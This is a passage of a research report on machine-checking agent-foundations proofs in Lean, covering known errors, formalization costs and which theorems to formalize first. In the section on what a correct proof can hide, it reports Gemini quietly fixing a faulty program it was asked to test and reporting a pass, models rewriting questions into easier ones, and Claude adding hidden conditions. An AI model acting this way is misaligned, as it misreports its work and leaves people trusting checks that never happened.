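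This market is easier to formalize than MarketMaker because its probabilities minimize a convex function, so their existence follows from compactness and doesn't require Brouwer's theorem. A Lean statement of the bound on α would need to include a qualification given in a footnote. One bettor exists only to prevent division by zero, and the bound is exact only in the limit as that bettor's starting wealth goes to zero.

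For infinite classes, the printed definition of dimension is missing a logarithm. It divides the number of small balls needed to cover the class by ln(1/ε), when it should divide the logarithm of that number. Under the printed definition, even a line segment would have infinite dimension. Lean would accept the definition but not the later claim that the linear bandit class has finite dimension.

With finitely many observations and rounds, a formalization can define expected reward without measure theory:

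```lean
noncomputable def totalReward {A O : Type*} [Fintype O]
    (r : A → O → ℝ) (learner : List (A × O) → A)
    (env : List (A × O) → A → O → ℝ) : ℕ → List (A × O) → ℝ
  | 0, _ => 0
  | n + 1, h => ∑ o, env h (learner h) o *
      (r (learner h) o +
        totalReward r learner env n (h ++ [(learner h, o)]))
```

Here `env h a o` is the probability of observation `o` after history `h` and action `a`. A learner's guarantee over T rounds is the infimum of `totalReward r learner env T []` over the environments the hypothesis allows. A randomized learner, such as Appel and Kosoy's, needs one more sum over actions. Kosoy and Pathak's theorem needs integrals, even though it has finitely many rounds, because its outcomes fill a ball.

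### What Lean already has

A Markov kernel assigns a probability distribution to each input in a measurable way, so it can represent an environment or a randomized policy. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem combines a kernel for each step into one probability distribution over infinite histories. The learnability theorem can be proved without Ionescu-Tulcea if the total reward is a discounted sum, because each step's expected reward depends only on finitely many observations.

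| Ingredient | Status in Lean | Where the proofs need it |
|---|---|---|
| Markov kernels | In Mathlib, as `ProbabilityTheory.Kernel` | Bandits with continuous outcomes |
| Ionescu-Tulcea theorem | In Mathlib, as `Kernel.traj` | Rewards that depend on a whole infinite history |
| Azuma–Hoeffding inequality | In Mathlib, in a form for sub-Gaussian variables | Kosoy and Pathak's step 1 |
| Sion's minimax theorem | Formalized by Antoine Chambert-Loir; a project should check whether Mathlib now includes it | Kosoy and Pathak's running time, not their regret bound |
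| Markov decision processes | In separate packages | Problems where actions change a visible state |
| Robust bandits | Apparently missing | All the bandit results |

The closest work is probably *lean-bandits*, a project led by Rémy Degenne. It models the interaction between a learner and an environment with Markov kernels, and covers regret bounds for standard algorithms such as UCB, which favours arms that might still turn out to be good. Each arm in those problems has a fixed reward distribution, so a robust version would have to add the adversary and the credal sets. Zhang's Lean library includes a proof that Q-learning converges, but doesn't cover worst-case guarantees.

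### Results that can bypass the duality theorem

The learnability theorem and the bandit bounds need only credal sets. So do the decision processes in the fourth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, where each state and action has a credal set of possible next states. With finitely many states and actions, and a reward R(s, a), the best discounted guarantee v satisfies

v(s) = maxₐ min over P of [(1 − γ)R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′)v(s′)],

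where P ranges over the credal set for s and a. Changing v by at most c changes the right side by at most γc, so Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Mathlib has, gives a unique solution. Choosing a maximizing action in each state then gives an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

Learning such a process from experience is much harder. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, and rewards normalized so that an episode's total is about 1, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound proportional to H√(S³AT) after T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the bound becomes informative only after about 400,000 episodes, even ignoring the constant and the logarithms. The proof also replaces an infinite-dimensional class of hypotheses with a simpler one and needs a special estimator, so formalizing it would be a poor first project.

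The results in the sequence's fifth part need more general objects than credal sets, but a project could define those objects as sets and prove the duality theorem later.

The forum proofs are short, but formalizing them would require repairing more definitions. The published papers are more precise but much longer. Appel and Kosoy's is 83 pages long in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, and the journal version of Kosoy's bandit paper is 75. Peer-reviewed proofs still need checking, as the missing logarithm shows. The proof of Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound is both short and precise, since it takes only a few pages and has explicit constants.

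## Would machine-checking expose errors in agent foundations proofs?

Machine-checking would almost certainly expose errors in agent foundations proofs, because readers have already found several without it. Most would probably be easy to repair. When a formalization doesn't simply confirm a published result, it usually ends in one of four ways:

- The theorem is false.
- The theorem is true, but its printed proof depends on a false lemma.
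- The printed proof has a gap that somebody can fill.
- The proof works, but the printed theorem isn't quite what it proves, often because a condition is missing.

A missing condition misleads only people who apply the theorem where the condition fails, but a false theorem may undermine every later result that uses it. A count that combines both kinds of error is therefore a poor guide to how much of a literature later work can rely on.

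### What formalizers have found

The cases closest to agent foundations come from KolmogorovMathlib, Milovanov's Lean library on algorithmic information theory. One is in Milovanov's own 2024 paper, which proved error bounds for predicting with one hypothesis at a time, using a lemma meant to hold uniformly over measures. The library contains a counterexample to that lemma and proofs of the paper's main convergence results. Some of the paper's other bounds, for restricted classes of hypotheses, needed correcting. The library also contains proofs of theorems about dynamical systems, based on a corrected blueprint, and counterexamples to the printed claims that were false.

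Another part of the library changes a construction that Cai and colleagues published in 2014, because the printed proof of one lemma appears to have a gap. Their theorem now has a Lean proof, but nobody has confirmed the gap with them. Lean can't settle whether the gap is real, because it checks only the argument the formalizer wrote, and the formalizer may have misread a terse step in the printed proof.

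The clearest example of a false theorem exposed by formalization comes from particle physics. In 2006, Maniatis and colleagues published a test for whether the potential energy in a model with two Higgs fields is stable, meaning that it can't fall without limit. Tooby-Smith found that this standard result was wrong while trying to add it to a physics library (*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, 2026).

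The potential has the form K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k), where K is a positive number and k is a vector of length at most 1. The 2006 test checks, for each k separately, that the potential doesn't fall without limit as K grows. If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the potential's lowest value for that k is −J₂²/(4J₄). But every k can have a finite lowest value even when no single lower bound holds for all k. Suppose J₂ = −x and J₄ = (1 − z)², where x and z are two components of k. On the circle x² + z² = 1, the lowest value is about −50 at z = 0.99 and about −5,000 at z = 0.9999. It falls without limit as z approaches 1, so this potential passes the test but isn't stable.

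Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work, because the test fails only on the boundary between stable and unstable potentials. Tooby-Smith also believes this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found by formalization, but Paulson (2020) had already reported one in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*. A colleague of Paulson's had used Isabelle to find a significant error in a quantum games paper with nearly a thousand citations.

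Gaps are much more common than false theorems. In an exchange with Paulson, Manuel Eberl suggests that formalizing any non-trivial pen-and-paper proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases, and calls this at most a slight exaggeration. Some gaps are hard to fill. Eberl cites one proof that nobody could easily repair, and the solution was to prove a stronger statement with a much more complicated proof.

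Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, used AI to formalize 14 papers in economics and computation, three of them only partially. One proof had a step too vague to follow, so the AI system proved the same bound more directly. Another paper had a badly stated theorem, that the variance of a product's rating strictly decreases as the rating system gives more weight to its prior. This fails if the product's quality is exactly 0 or 1, because every rating is then the same and the variance is already zero. In a third paper, a bound appears to lack a factor of 2, but the result that depends on it still holds with the corrected bound.

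Even the best journals print theorems with missing conditions. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, formalized the main theorems of 50 papers, and seven turned out to be false as printed. For example, one theorem has an upper bound with the factor log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number. When ℓ = 1 the bound is zero, but the quantity it is supposed to bound is positive. Terence Tao made a similar slip, later fixed with a footnote, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. A step in his proof needed n − 3 to be positive, but he had assumed only that n was greater than 2, which allows n = 3.

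Definitions can have missing cases too. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a student describes using Claude Opus 4.7 to check eight theorems from their own paper on computer arithmetic. Claude found a counterexample showing that the paper hadn't fully defined one kind of rounding. After the student fixed the definition, Claude found another counterexample, and one theorem needed an extra condition.

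### How common are the errors?

These projects don't give a representative error rate, because none of them chose its papers at random. For example, *LeanMarathon*, an AI system, was tested on two papers about problems posed by Paul Erdős. *LeanMarathon* (2026) says its developers chose them because AI had helped to discover their proofs, and such proofs most need a machine check.

| Project | How the papers were chosen | Result |
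|---|---|---|
| Browning and colleagues | 50 of 207 recent *Annals* papers, mostly those with the easiest theorems to state | 7 theorems (14%) false as printed, mostly for lack of a trivial condition |
| Garg | 8 of Garg's own papers and 6 classics, mostly award winners | No fatal mistakes; at least 4 papers needed a correction, a clarification or a different proof step |
| *LeanMarathon* | 2 recent papers with AI-assisted proofs | All 7 target theorems confirmed |
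| UW PLSE | The student's own paper | An incomplete definition and a missing condition |
| Tooby-Smith | A standard reference that seemed unlikely to contain an error | Main stability theorem false |

Most of the choices favour clean, famous or familiar papers, so an obscure paper may well be less reliable. Garg also set aside at least one paper because the AI system couldn't fill in the steps it left out, and papers like that aren't counted. On the other hand, people are more likely to write up a formalization that finds an error. Tooby-Smith worries that physics may contain many such errors, since the paper with the error was one of the first anyone tried to formalize, but one paper isn't enough to estimate how common they are.

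The better-supported conclusion is that missing conditions and small gaps are common, while false main theorems are rare in well-read papers.

### What carries over to agent foundations

Agent foundations has long proofs, few readers and little refereeing. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists published proofs that turned out to be wrong. It also cites the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who warned that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. His warning applies fairly well to long appendices that respected researchers post on forums.

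All four kinds of error have already turned up in the field:

- *False results.* Some of Vanessa and Diffractor's results on the topology of infradistributions were wrong.
- *A false lemma under a true theorem.* Human readers refuted the resampling result for natural latents, but the conjecture it was meant to support is true.
- *Repairable gaps.* Several of Garrabrant's proofs about finite factored sets skip a condition.
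- *Badly stated results.* Appel and Kosoy's definition of dimension lacks a logarithm, and Kosoy and Pathak's headline theorem lacks a condition that its running time depends on.

The known errors in *Logical Induction* and the work on factored sets are harmless. The error in the natural latents work is the best evidence that formalization would have helped, because people had already dismissed numerical counterexamples.

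Changing definitions are another reason to expect errors. Infra-Bayesianism has changed its topology and often swaps payoffs for losses. After such a change, an author working on paper has to remember which proofs used the old definition, while Lean rechecks them all and marks the ones that fail. De Moura quotes Tao on a project that improved a constant from 12 to 11. Tao changed the number in the main theorem, and about 90% of the thousands of lines still worked. In agent foundations, rechecking proofs after changes may be more useful than the first check.

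### Readers find errors too

Expert readers can be very good at finding errors. The mathematician George Bergman wrote 51 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews* and found errors in a third of the papers, by Leslie Lamport's count, which Bernstein cites. That rate is higher than in the *Annals* project, but Lamport counted any incorrect statement in a proof or result that the author had believed, whereas Browning and colleagues looked only at the main theorems.

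Such readers are scarce, however, and may find an error only years later. A 1970 theorem about complex functions stood for almost 50 years, and other mathematicians extended it, before someone noticed a flaw in its proof. The theorem turned out to be false. An encryption method called OCB2 became an international standard based on a 2004 proof, and in 2018 two researchers found an error in the proof and practical attacks on the method.

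Language models can now help check papers with less effort. Browning and colleagues found the seven missing conditions by asking AI systems to compare each paper with its formal statement and to try special cases, before anyone had formalized the proofs. An agent foundations project could get much of the same benefit by writing precise statements and testing them on extreme cases. But as Garg points out, a model's failure to find an error doesn't establish that there isn't one.

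Many formalizations also confirm the original. Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 trying to prove a theorem and still had doubts about it, but a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. By 2 October 2026, about six weeks after the 50 *Annals* theorems were released as a public challenge, 40 had accepted formal proofs. The other ten may be true and merely difficult. A formal proof need not follow the printed one, so it can confirm a theorem whose original proof is wrong.

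*Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants* (2026) argues that Lean enthusiasts misunderstand how people produce mathematical knowledge, and that human review is what makes a result trustworthy. This argument has some force in a subject with many referees, but it is a weak reason not to machine-check forum proofs, most of which have never been refereed.

### What a correct proof can hide

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a January 2026 LessWrong essay by Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel, is the best-known warning about relying on formal proofs. Its section *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* is about AI systems that exploit a proof assistant, but many of the problems the essay describes can happen without bad intent.

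One common mistake is to define a concept so that the theorem becomes trivial. Dougherty and von Hippel imagine someone who translates Python programs into Lean and proves that the translation preserves their behaviour, but only by assuming that every program halts. In agent foundations, a theorem about learning would be equally trivial if its definition of an environment excluded everything that was hard to learn. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. The assumptions in Li's version of expected utility contradict each other for any agent with a strict preference.

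An AI system may also solve an easier problem than the one it received. Dougherty and von Hippel gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked for a test. Gemini corrected the program while copying it, tested the corrected version and reported that it passed. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar error in mathematics, where a model rewrites a question to make it easier to prove and never shows that the new question is equivalent to the original.

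Extra assumptions have the same effect and are easier to miss. In UW PLSE's account, the student noticed that Claude had added conditions to some theorems. When the student asked Claude to remove them, it got stuck several times and then produced the first counterexample. The added conditions had been hiding real errors in the paper, which anyone who checked only whether Lean accepted the file would have missed.

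Proof assistants can fail. Dougherty and von Hippel counted 83 reports of bugs that let Agda prove a contradiction, nine still open. One commenter replied that Lean's kernel had no known holes, and attributed Lean's other weaknesses to a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a bug that made Lean mark an invalid proof as checked. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such bugs are a good reason to recheck important proofs with a current version and an independent kernel, but an honest project is much more likely to go wrong in its definitions.

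Finally, a theorem can state exactly what its author intended and still not apply to any real agent. *Formal Verification is Overrated* finds substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. Theorems about AIXI and logical inductors concern specifications that nobody can run at a useful scale. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* is pessimistic about starting from real systems instead. One attempt to prove facts about a neural network took a lot of resources even for a toy problem, and the essay concludes that proofs about state-of-the-art models would take too many.

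Dougherty and von Hippel give the example of a program that controls a nuclear reactor. A theorem about the program could include a model of how the reactor's temperature changes, but the model might be wrong. The theorem could instead allow the temperature to change in any way, much as an infra-Bayesian law allows for many environments. That theorem would be stronger, but without some limit on the temperature there may be no useful guarantee to prove, and Lean can't help decide which assumptions to make.

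### Checking the statement

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes a division of labour: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Checking the question is difficult. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months, and people with experience of Lean reviewed each one, but AI systems then found mistakes in 11. The project made more errors of its own than it found in the *Annals*. It corrected them before release, and nobody has reported any since. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of open problems, has needed 511 such corrections.

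One safeguard is for a second person to write the statement independently and then prove that the two versions agree, as a reader did for natural latents. Garg automates a weaker form of this check. One language model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without access to the paper, and another compares the result with the original. This check rated 290 of the 293 statements in the library as matching. However, the same AI system wrote the Lean, so the check may have repeated its errors. Browning and colleagues used models from two companies, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

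Test examples can catch mistakes that a reader would miss. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and let h(f) be the smaller of a bet's two payoffs. Then h is an infradistribution, since it values each bet by its worst case. If h(f) is the larger payoff instead, h isn't an infradistribution, because it isn't concave. A bet that pays 1 only on the first outcome and a bet that pays 1 only on the second would each be worth 1, but an equal mixture of them would be worth 0.5. If somebody wrote "convex" instead of "concave" in the Lean definition, perhaps after copying a convention from a paper that uses losses, both tests would fail. A project can keep such tests in the library, so that Lean repeats them whenever a definition changes. An example that meets all of a theorem's assumptions also shows that they don't contradict each other.

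Expert review is the hardest safeguard to provide. Garg's workflow puts each paper's definitions and theorems in one short file, so a reviewer can ignore proofs that may run to more than 100,000 lines, and it lists any added assumptions in a report. Even so, people had reviewed only 10 of the 293 statements by June 2026. They were unsure about two of the 10 because these relied on the library's own definitions of convexity and of a minimum, which somebody would have to check separately. Garg couldn't tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, was the right one.

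Even fewer people know both agent foundations and Lean, but most of the theorems' authors are still active and could answer questions. Browning and colleagues wrote to authors when the intended meaning was unclear. One commenter on Dougherty and von Hippel's essay writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are honest ones.

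## How much work would each formalization take?

One or two people using AI provers could probably formalize most of the theorems discussed so far in one week to five months each. By hand, the same theorems would take one month to three years each. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much of the necessary background Lean's libraries lack, or how long people will need to agree on definitions.

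### What other projects took

Before language models could write Lean well, a major formalization usually took years. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) lists 11 years for the Kepler conjecture (on the densest packing of spheres), six years for the odd order theorem (on finite groups) and a year and a half for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a theorem of Peter Scholze's. A short proof that needed little new background could be formalized much faster. In late 2023, Terence Tao and volunteers took about three weeks to formalize the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, a result in combinatorics.

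Language models have since made large projects much quicker. Freer (2026), in *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem*, announced a project on exchangeable sequences, which are random sequences whose probabilities don't depend on the order of the terms. The theorem is that any infinite sequence of this kind behaves like repeated draws from a single unknown distribution. *Clawristotle* (2026) is a repository with two smaller projects, one on a model of plasma and one in algebraic geometry. At the other extreme are Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. AI systems wrote most or all of the Lean in every project in this table:

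| Project | People | Time | Lines | AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's theorem, three proofs (Freer) | One | Just under 3 months | 43,500 | – |
| Plasma theorem (*Clawristotle*) | Mathematicians steering agents | 10 days | 10,445 | $6,300 |
| Algebraic geometry theorem (*Clawristotle*) | Mathematicians steering agents | 35 days | 5,061 | $15,000 |
| Typical economics paper (Garg) | One | About a week's subscription quota | 14,469 (median) | $900 |
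| Three Erdős problems (*LeanMarathon*) | None during the runs | – | 14,592 | $813 |
| Poincaré conjecture (Zhang and colleagues) | Three engineers, plus mathematicians | Just over 2 weeks, after 4 months of preparation | 3.2 million | $25,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, on its own model) | One, giving occasional instructions | 11 days | 13 million | $300,000 at list prices |

The costs aren't strictly comparable. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculated the $300,000 by pricing Anthropic's six billion output tokens at the public rate for a similar model, which is not what Anthropic spent. Garg's $900 comes from dividing $16,416 worth of tokens among 13 papers and about five more in progress, but Garg used a free subscription from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues' $25,000 includes servers, and they mostly used subscriptions, which cost less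 than paying per token.

The number of lines is a poor guide to cost. The algebraic geometry project cost about $3 per line, nearly 400 times the rate for the Poincaré project.

Comparisons between old and new projects need similar care. Min and colleagues note that people took a year and a half to formalize the prime number theorem, while Math Inc., a startup, reports that its AI-assisted formalization of a stronger version took three weeks. But they also point out that the later project could use the complex analysis already in Mathlib and a blueprint written by human experts.

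### What makes a formalization expensive

The amount of background a proof relies on matters more than its printed length. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, so 13 million lines is about 100,000 lines per page. Anthropic counts about 2.5 million of those lines as generated boilerplate, but most of the rest exist because the agents also had to formalize the literature that the proof relies on. The book that the Poincaré project follows mentions a classical result about smooth structures in an opening footnote, and the formalization of that footnote takes about 650,000 lines.

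A good library reduces the work. Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on stable marriages took only 388 lines to formalize in Garg's project, because the shared library already covered matching. A paper on how ride-hailing platforms should raise prices at busy times took 142,131 lines, many of them for continuous probability.

Garg describes four options for when a result is missing from the libraries: wait for somebody else to formalize it, assume it, prove it, or find a proof that doesn't need it. Garg assumed standard results in complexity theory for two papers, which are therefore only partly formalized. A project to formalize logical induction would face the same choice about polynomial time.

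Unstable definitions add effort in a different way, because they can make finished work useless. Zhang and colleagues first gave their agents broad tasks, such as formalizing a chapter, and mathematicians reviewed the code afterwards. This produced about 500,000 lines, but progress was slow. In September 2026 the team started again with 90 milestones, each consisting of a Lean statement and the definitions it needed, and mathematicians reviewed these before or during the work on the proofs. They found, for example, that a milestone about deforming curves lacked an assumption. It required a ring-shaped surface joining two curves, but its conditions didn't guarantee that one existed, so an agent could have spent days trying to prove a statement that didn't follow from its assumptions.

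Anthropic's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that kept a shared graph of theorem statements. Both teams therefore improved their results by changing how they organized the statements.

### What AI provers can do now

AI provers are now very good at proving statements that somebody else has written in Lean. By 23 November 2026, Axiom Math's prover had solved 264 problems on Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, including the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions and Milnor's theorem that some seven-dimensional shapes are topologically spheres but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere.

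One of the solved problems, proving that a machine can multiply two n-digit numbers in O(n log n) time, is especially relevant to logical induction. The statement uses Mathlib's machines with finitely many stacks, so an AI prover has already established a demanding time bound for an explicit machine. The efficient traders of logical induction need only polynomial bounds, which are much looser.

Size is no longer much of an obstacle either. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November, and the Lean FRO confirmed the next day that Lean's checker had accepted it. Smaller teams can benefit too. Anthropic reports that three of its researchers, using only their personal Claude subscriptions, took three days to formalize Vinogradov's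 theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Starting from a paper is harder because the AI system also has to write the statements. When *AIProver*'s developers tested their own system on formalizing research mathematics, Claude Code succeeded 41.9% of the time by itself and 79.8% of the time with AIProver's help, at $1.55 per attempt. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports formalizing the main theorems of seven research papers, but only two of the proofs were complete without extra axioms.

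AI systems can also construct definitions if someone specifies what properties the definitions must have. One problem on the leaderboard asks the solver to define the Jacobian of a curve, an object in algebraic geometry, and prove that the definition has the Jacobian's characterizing property, so a solver can't pass by defining something else. Agent foundations often lacks such a specification. For instance, nobody has settled what orthogonality should mean with infinitely many factors, or which maps a higher-order infra-Bayesian logic should allow. AI provers can test proposed answers quickly, but they can't decide which concept the researchers want.

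### How to estimate a new project

Nobody appears to have published estimates for the targets in agent foundations, so the figures below are this report's own. They start from the number of pages of ordinary mathematics that a project has to formalize, including missing library parts, and use four rates:

- *Lines by hand:* 100 to 300 per page. This is a judgment, not a measurement.
- *Time by hand:* 3 to 15 working days per page. The mathematician Floris van Doorn, in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, puts the time for a one-page textbook proof at several days or even several weeks, when all the concepts are already available in Lean.
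- *Lines with AI:* two to five times as many as by hand, since AI systems tend to write long proofs. Garg calls the code in EconCSLib bloated.
- *Time with AI:* half a day to two working days per page, for one person who understands the subject. This includes checking the definitions and statements.

At the last rate, a 20-page project would take two to eight weeks. That is close to the times for the *Clawristotle* projects and to the month Lorell spent on natural latents.

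Freer's formalization of de Finetti's theorem gives a rough check. At the highest rate of 1,500 AI-written lines per page, its 43,500 lines correspond to 29 pages, which should take 3 to 12 weeks. Freer took a little under three months, at the top of that range, with models from 2025 and early 2026. The formalization includes three proofs that share a common ending, so a single proof would have needed more than a third of the lines (Freer, 2026, *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*).

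The method greatly overestimates the time for projects that run many agents at once. It would predict at least four years for formalizing the Poincaré conjecture, which took less than five months including preparation. The times below therefore assume one person with ordinary subscriptions. A well-funded team could finish much sooner, but only after settling the statements.

### The logical induction existence theorem

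The smallest useful target in logical induction is proving that a market exists that no trader on a given countable list can exploit. This leaves out computation, so it requires only about 12 of Garrabrant and colleagues' 16 pages of definitions and construction. Proving Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from Kuhn's lemma would add about eight pages, unless Lean 4 already has the theorem.

| Part | Pages | Lines by hand |
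|---|---|---|
| Definitions and test examples | 3 | 300–900 |
| Kuhn's lemma and fixed points | 8 | 800–2,400 |
| MarketMaker | 1 | 100–300 |
| Budgeter | 3 | 300–900 |
| TradingFirm | 4 | 400–1,200 |
| LIA | 1 | 100–300 |
| Total | 20 | 2,000–6,000 |

MarketMaker is short to formalize once the fixed-point theorem is available. The one difficulty is that Kuhn's lemma applies only to a cube with finitely many dimensions, while a strategy trades finitely many sentences but the size of its trades may depend on the prices of infinitely many others. The project can avoid this problem by setting the price of every sentence the strategy doesn't trade that day to 0, since those prices don't affect the strategy's profit.

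Budgeter and TradingFirm take more pages because of their finiteness and convergence arguments. The project also needs a proof that the trades remain continuous after Budgeter reduces them.

At 3 to 15 working days per page, the whole project would take 60 to 300 working days by hand, or about 3 to 14 months. With AI provers, it would take 10 to 40 working days (2 to 8 weeks) and produce 4,000 to 30,000 lines. Based on the comparison projects, the AI would cost roughly $1,000 to $15,000.

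If somebody has already proved Brouwer's theorem in Lean 4, only 12 pages remain to be formalized, which would take 2 to 9 months by hand or 1 to 5 weeks with AI provers. The existing Isabelle proof could also be translated. Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, reports translating all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean with about two person-days of work. It estimates that doing this by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. Both numbers are the company's own, but translation should be easier than starting from a paper, because every definition has already been formalized.

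### Estimates for the other targets

The page counts cover only what each project would have to add to existing libraries. The counts in the later logical induction rows apply once the existence theorem is finished.

| Target | Pages | Lines by hand | Months by hand | Lines with AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite factored sets: fundamental theorem | 12 | 1,200–3,600 | 2–9 | 2,400–18,000 | 1–5 |
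| Cartesian frames: basic definitions and subagents | 6 | 600–1,800 | 1–4 | 1,200–9,000 | 1–2 |
| AIXI: self-optimization theorem | 6 | 600–1,800 | 1–4 | 1,200–9,000 | 1–2 |
| AIXI: bounds on its computability | 40 | 4,000–12,000 | 6–29 | 8,000–60,000 | 4–16 |
| Logical induction: existence | 20 | 2,000–6,000 | 3–14 | 4,000–30,000 | 2–8 |
| Logical induction: a computable market | +20 | 2,000–6,000 | 3–14 | 4,000–30,000 | 2–8 |
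| Logical induction: provability induction | +15 | 1,500–4,500 | 2–11 | 3,000–22,500 | 2–6 |
| Logical induction: self-trust | +50 | 5,000–15,000 | 7–36 | 10,000–75,000 | 5–20 |
| Tiling: the finite chain of theories | 8 | 800–2,400 | 1–6 | 1,600–12,000 | 1–3 |
| Tiling: agents that use T_κ | 40 | 4,000–12,000 | 6–29 | 8,000–60,000 | 4–16 |
| Infradistributions: duality on compact spaces | 20 | 2,000–6,000 | 3–14 | 4,000–30,000 | 2–8 |
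| Infra-Bayesian learnability theorem | 5 | 500–1,500 | 1–4 | 1,000–7,500 | 1–2 |
| Robust bandits: Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound | 10 | 1,000–3,000 | 1–7 | 2,000–15,000 | 1–4 |

The counts for factored sets, logical induction and duality come mostly from the lengths of the printed proofs. The other counts depend more on judgment, especially the 40-page counts for AIXI's computability and for agents that use T_κ, where much of the work would be groundwork.

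The low estimate for the regret bound leaves out the claim that the learner runs in polynomial time, and the row for Cartesian frames leaves out the operations that need category theory.

Self-trust is by far the largest target. Formalizing it from scratch would require all four stages of logical induction, which run to about 105 pages. That would take 10 to 42 weeks with AI provers, and more than a year by hand even at the fastest rate.

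### What would make the estimates wrong

An error in a printed proof could make any of these estimates meaningless. For natural latents, an estimate based on the proof printed in 2025 would have left out the main task, which was finding a correct proof. This risk is greatest for the forum proofs. AI provers reduce it somewhat because they can repair some gaps.

The estimates for theorems about computation are probably the most likely to be too low. *Ripple* (2026) describes an AI-written Lean library of about 768,000 lines on computing with chemical reactions. One construction, which shows that a restricted kind of system can carry out any computation, takes about 161,000 lines, more than five times the upper estimate for adding a computable market. The subject is different, but both projects require describing complicated procedures in a basic model of computation and proving that they work.

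Following the printed proof can also take more work than finding any proof. Zhang and colleagues' agents didn't always take the same route as the book. In a more serious case, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team found a mismatch between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Lean proof accompanying it. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. Any proof is enough to establish that a theorem is true, but to check a paper's own argument, the agents have to follow it step by step, which may take extra time on steps they would otherwise avoid.

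The estimates also assume that the authors answer questions and that no definition changes during the work. If Kosoy changed the definition of an infradistribution again, people would have to re-review the statements.

None of the estimates include getting the results into Mathlib. According to The Next Web, Mathlib doesn't currently accept AI reviews, and human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code. In September, Mathlib had about 3,000 open proposals, more than 600 of them awaiting review. A project could publish its own package the day it finished, but a general result such as Kuhn's lemma might take much longer to get into Mathlib.

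## Which theorems should be formalized first, and is it worth doing?

The best theorem to formalize first depends on the goal. Someone who wants to find errors should start with Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound for robust bandits. Someone building a shared library should start with Hutter's self-optimization theorem, and someone looking for problems to give an AI prover should start with natural latents. Projects that take a few weeks are probably worth doing for any of these reasons, but those that take most of a year are still hard to justify.

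### Criteria that conflict

An ideal target would be cheap, useful to later work, likely to contain a hidden error, built on stable definitions, and important to alignment. No theorem is all of these, because the criteria conflict:

- The proofs most likely to hide errors are long and have few readers, so they are also expensive to formalize.
- Theories that people are actively developing tend to have changing definitions. A definition may be stable only because nobody works on it any more.
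- The most reusable results, such as Brouwer's theorem, have nothing to do with AI. The theorems closest to alignment, such as self-trust, need the most groundwork.

The weeks in the table below are the earlier estimates for one person using AI provers, and the ratings are judgments. "Hidden error" means a serious error that nobody has found yet. "Importance" means how directly the theorem bears on whether people could understand or trust an AI system.

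| Target | Weeks | Reuse | Hidden error | Stability | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents: guaranteed translation | Under 1 | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Factored sets: fundamental theorem | 1–5 | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Cartesian frames: subagents | 1–2 | Low | Low | High | Low |
| AIXI: self-optimization | 1–2 | High | Low | High | Low |
| AIXI: computability bounds | 4–16 | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
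| Logical induction: existence | 2–8 | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Logical induction: self-trust, from scratch | 10–42 | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Tiling: finite chain | 1–3 | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Tiling: agents that use T_κ | 4–16 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Infradistributions: duality | 2–8 | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Infra-Bayesian learnability | 1–2 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
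| Robust bandits: regret bound | 1–4 | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

The translation theorem takes little work to formalize because its proof combines two standard inequalities. The reuse ratings for AIXI and logical induction partly reflect recent activity. LessWrong's index lists the launch of a group called AIXI Labs in July 2026, an algorithm for mixing computable measures in August, and the start of a series building on logical induction in September.

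### If the aim is to find errors

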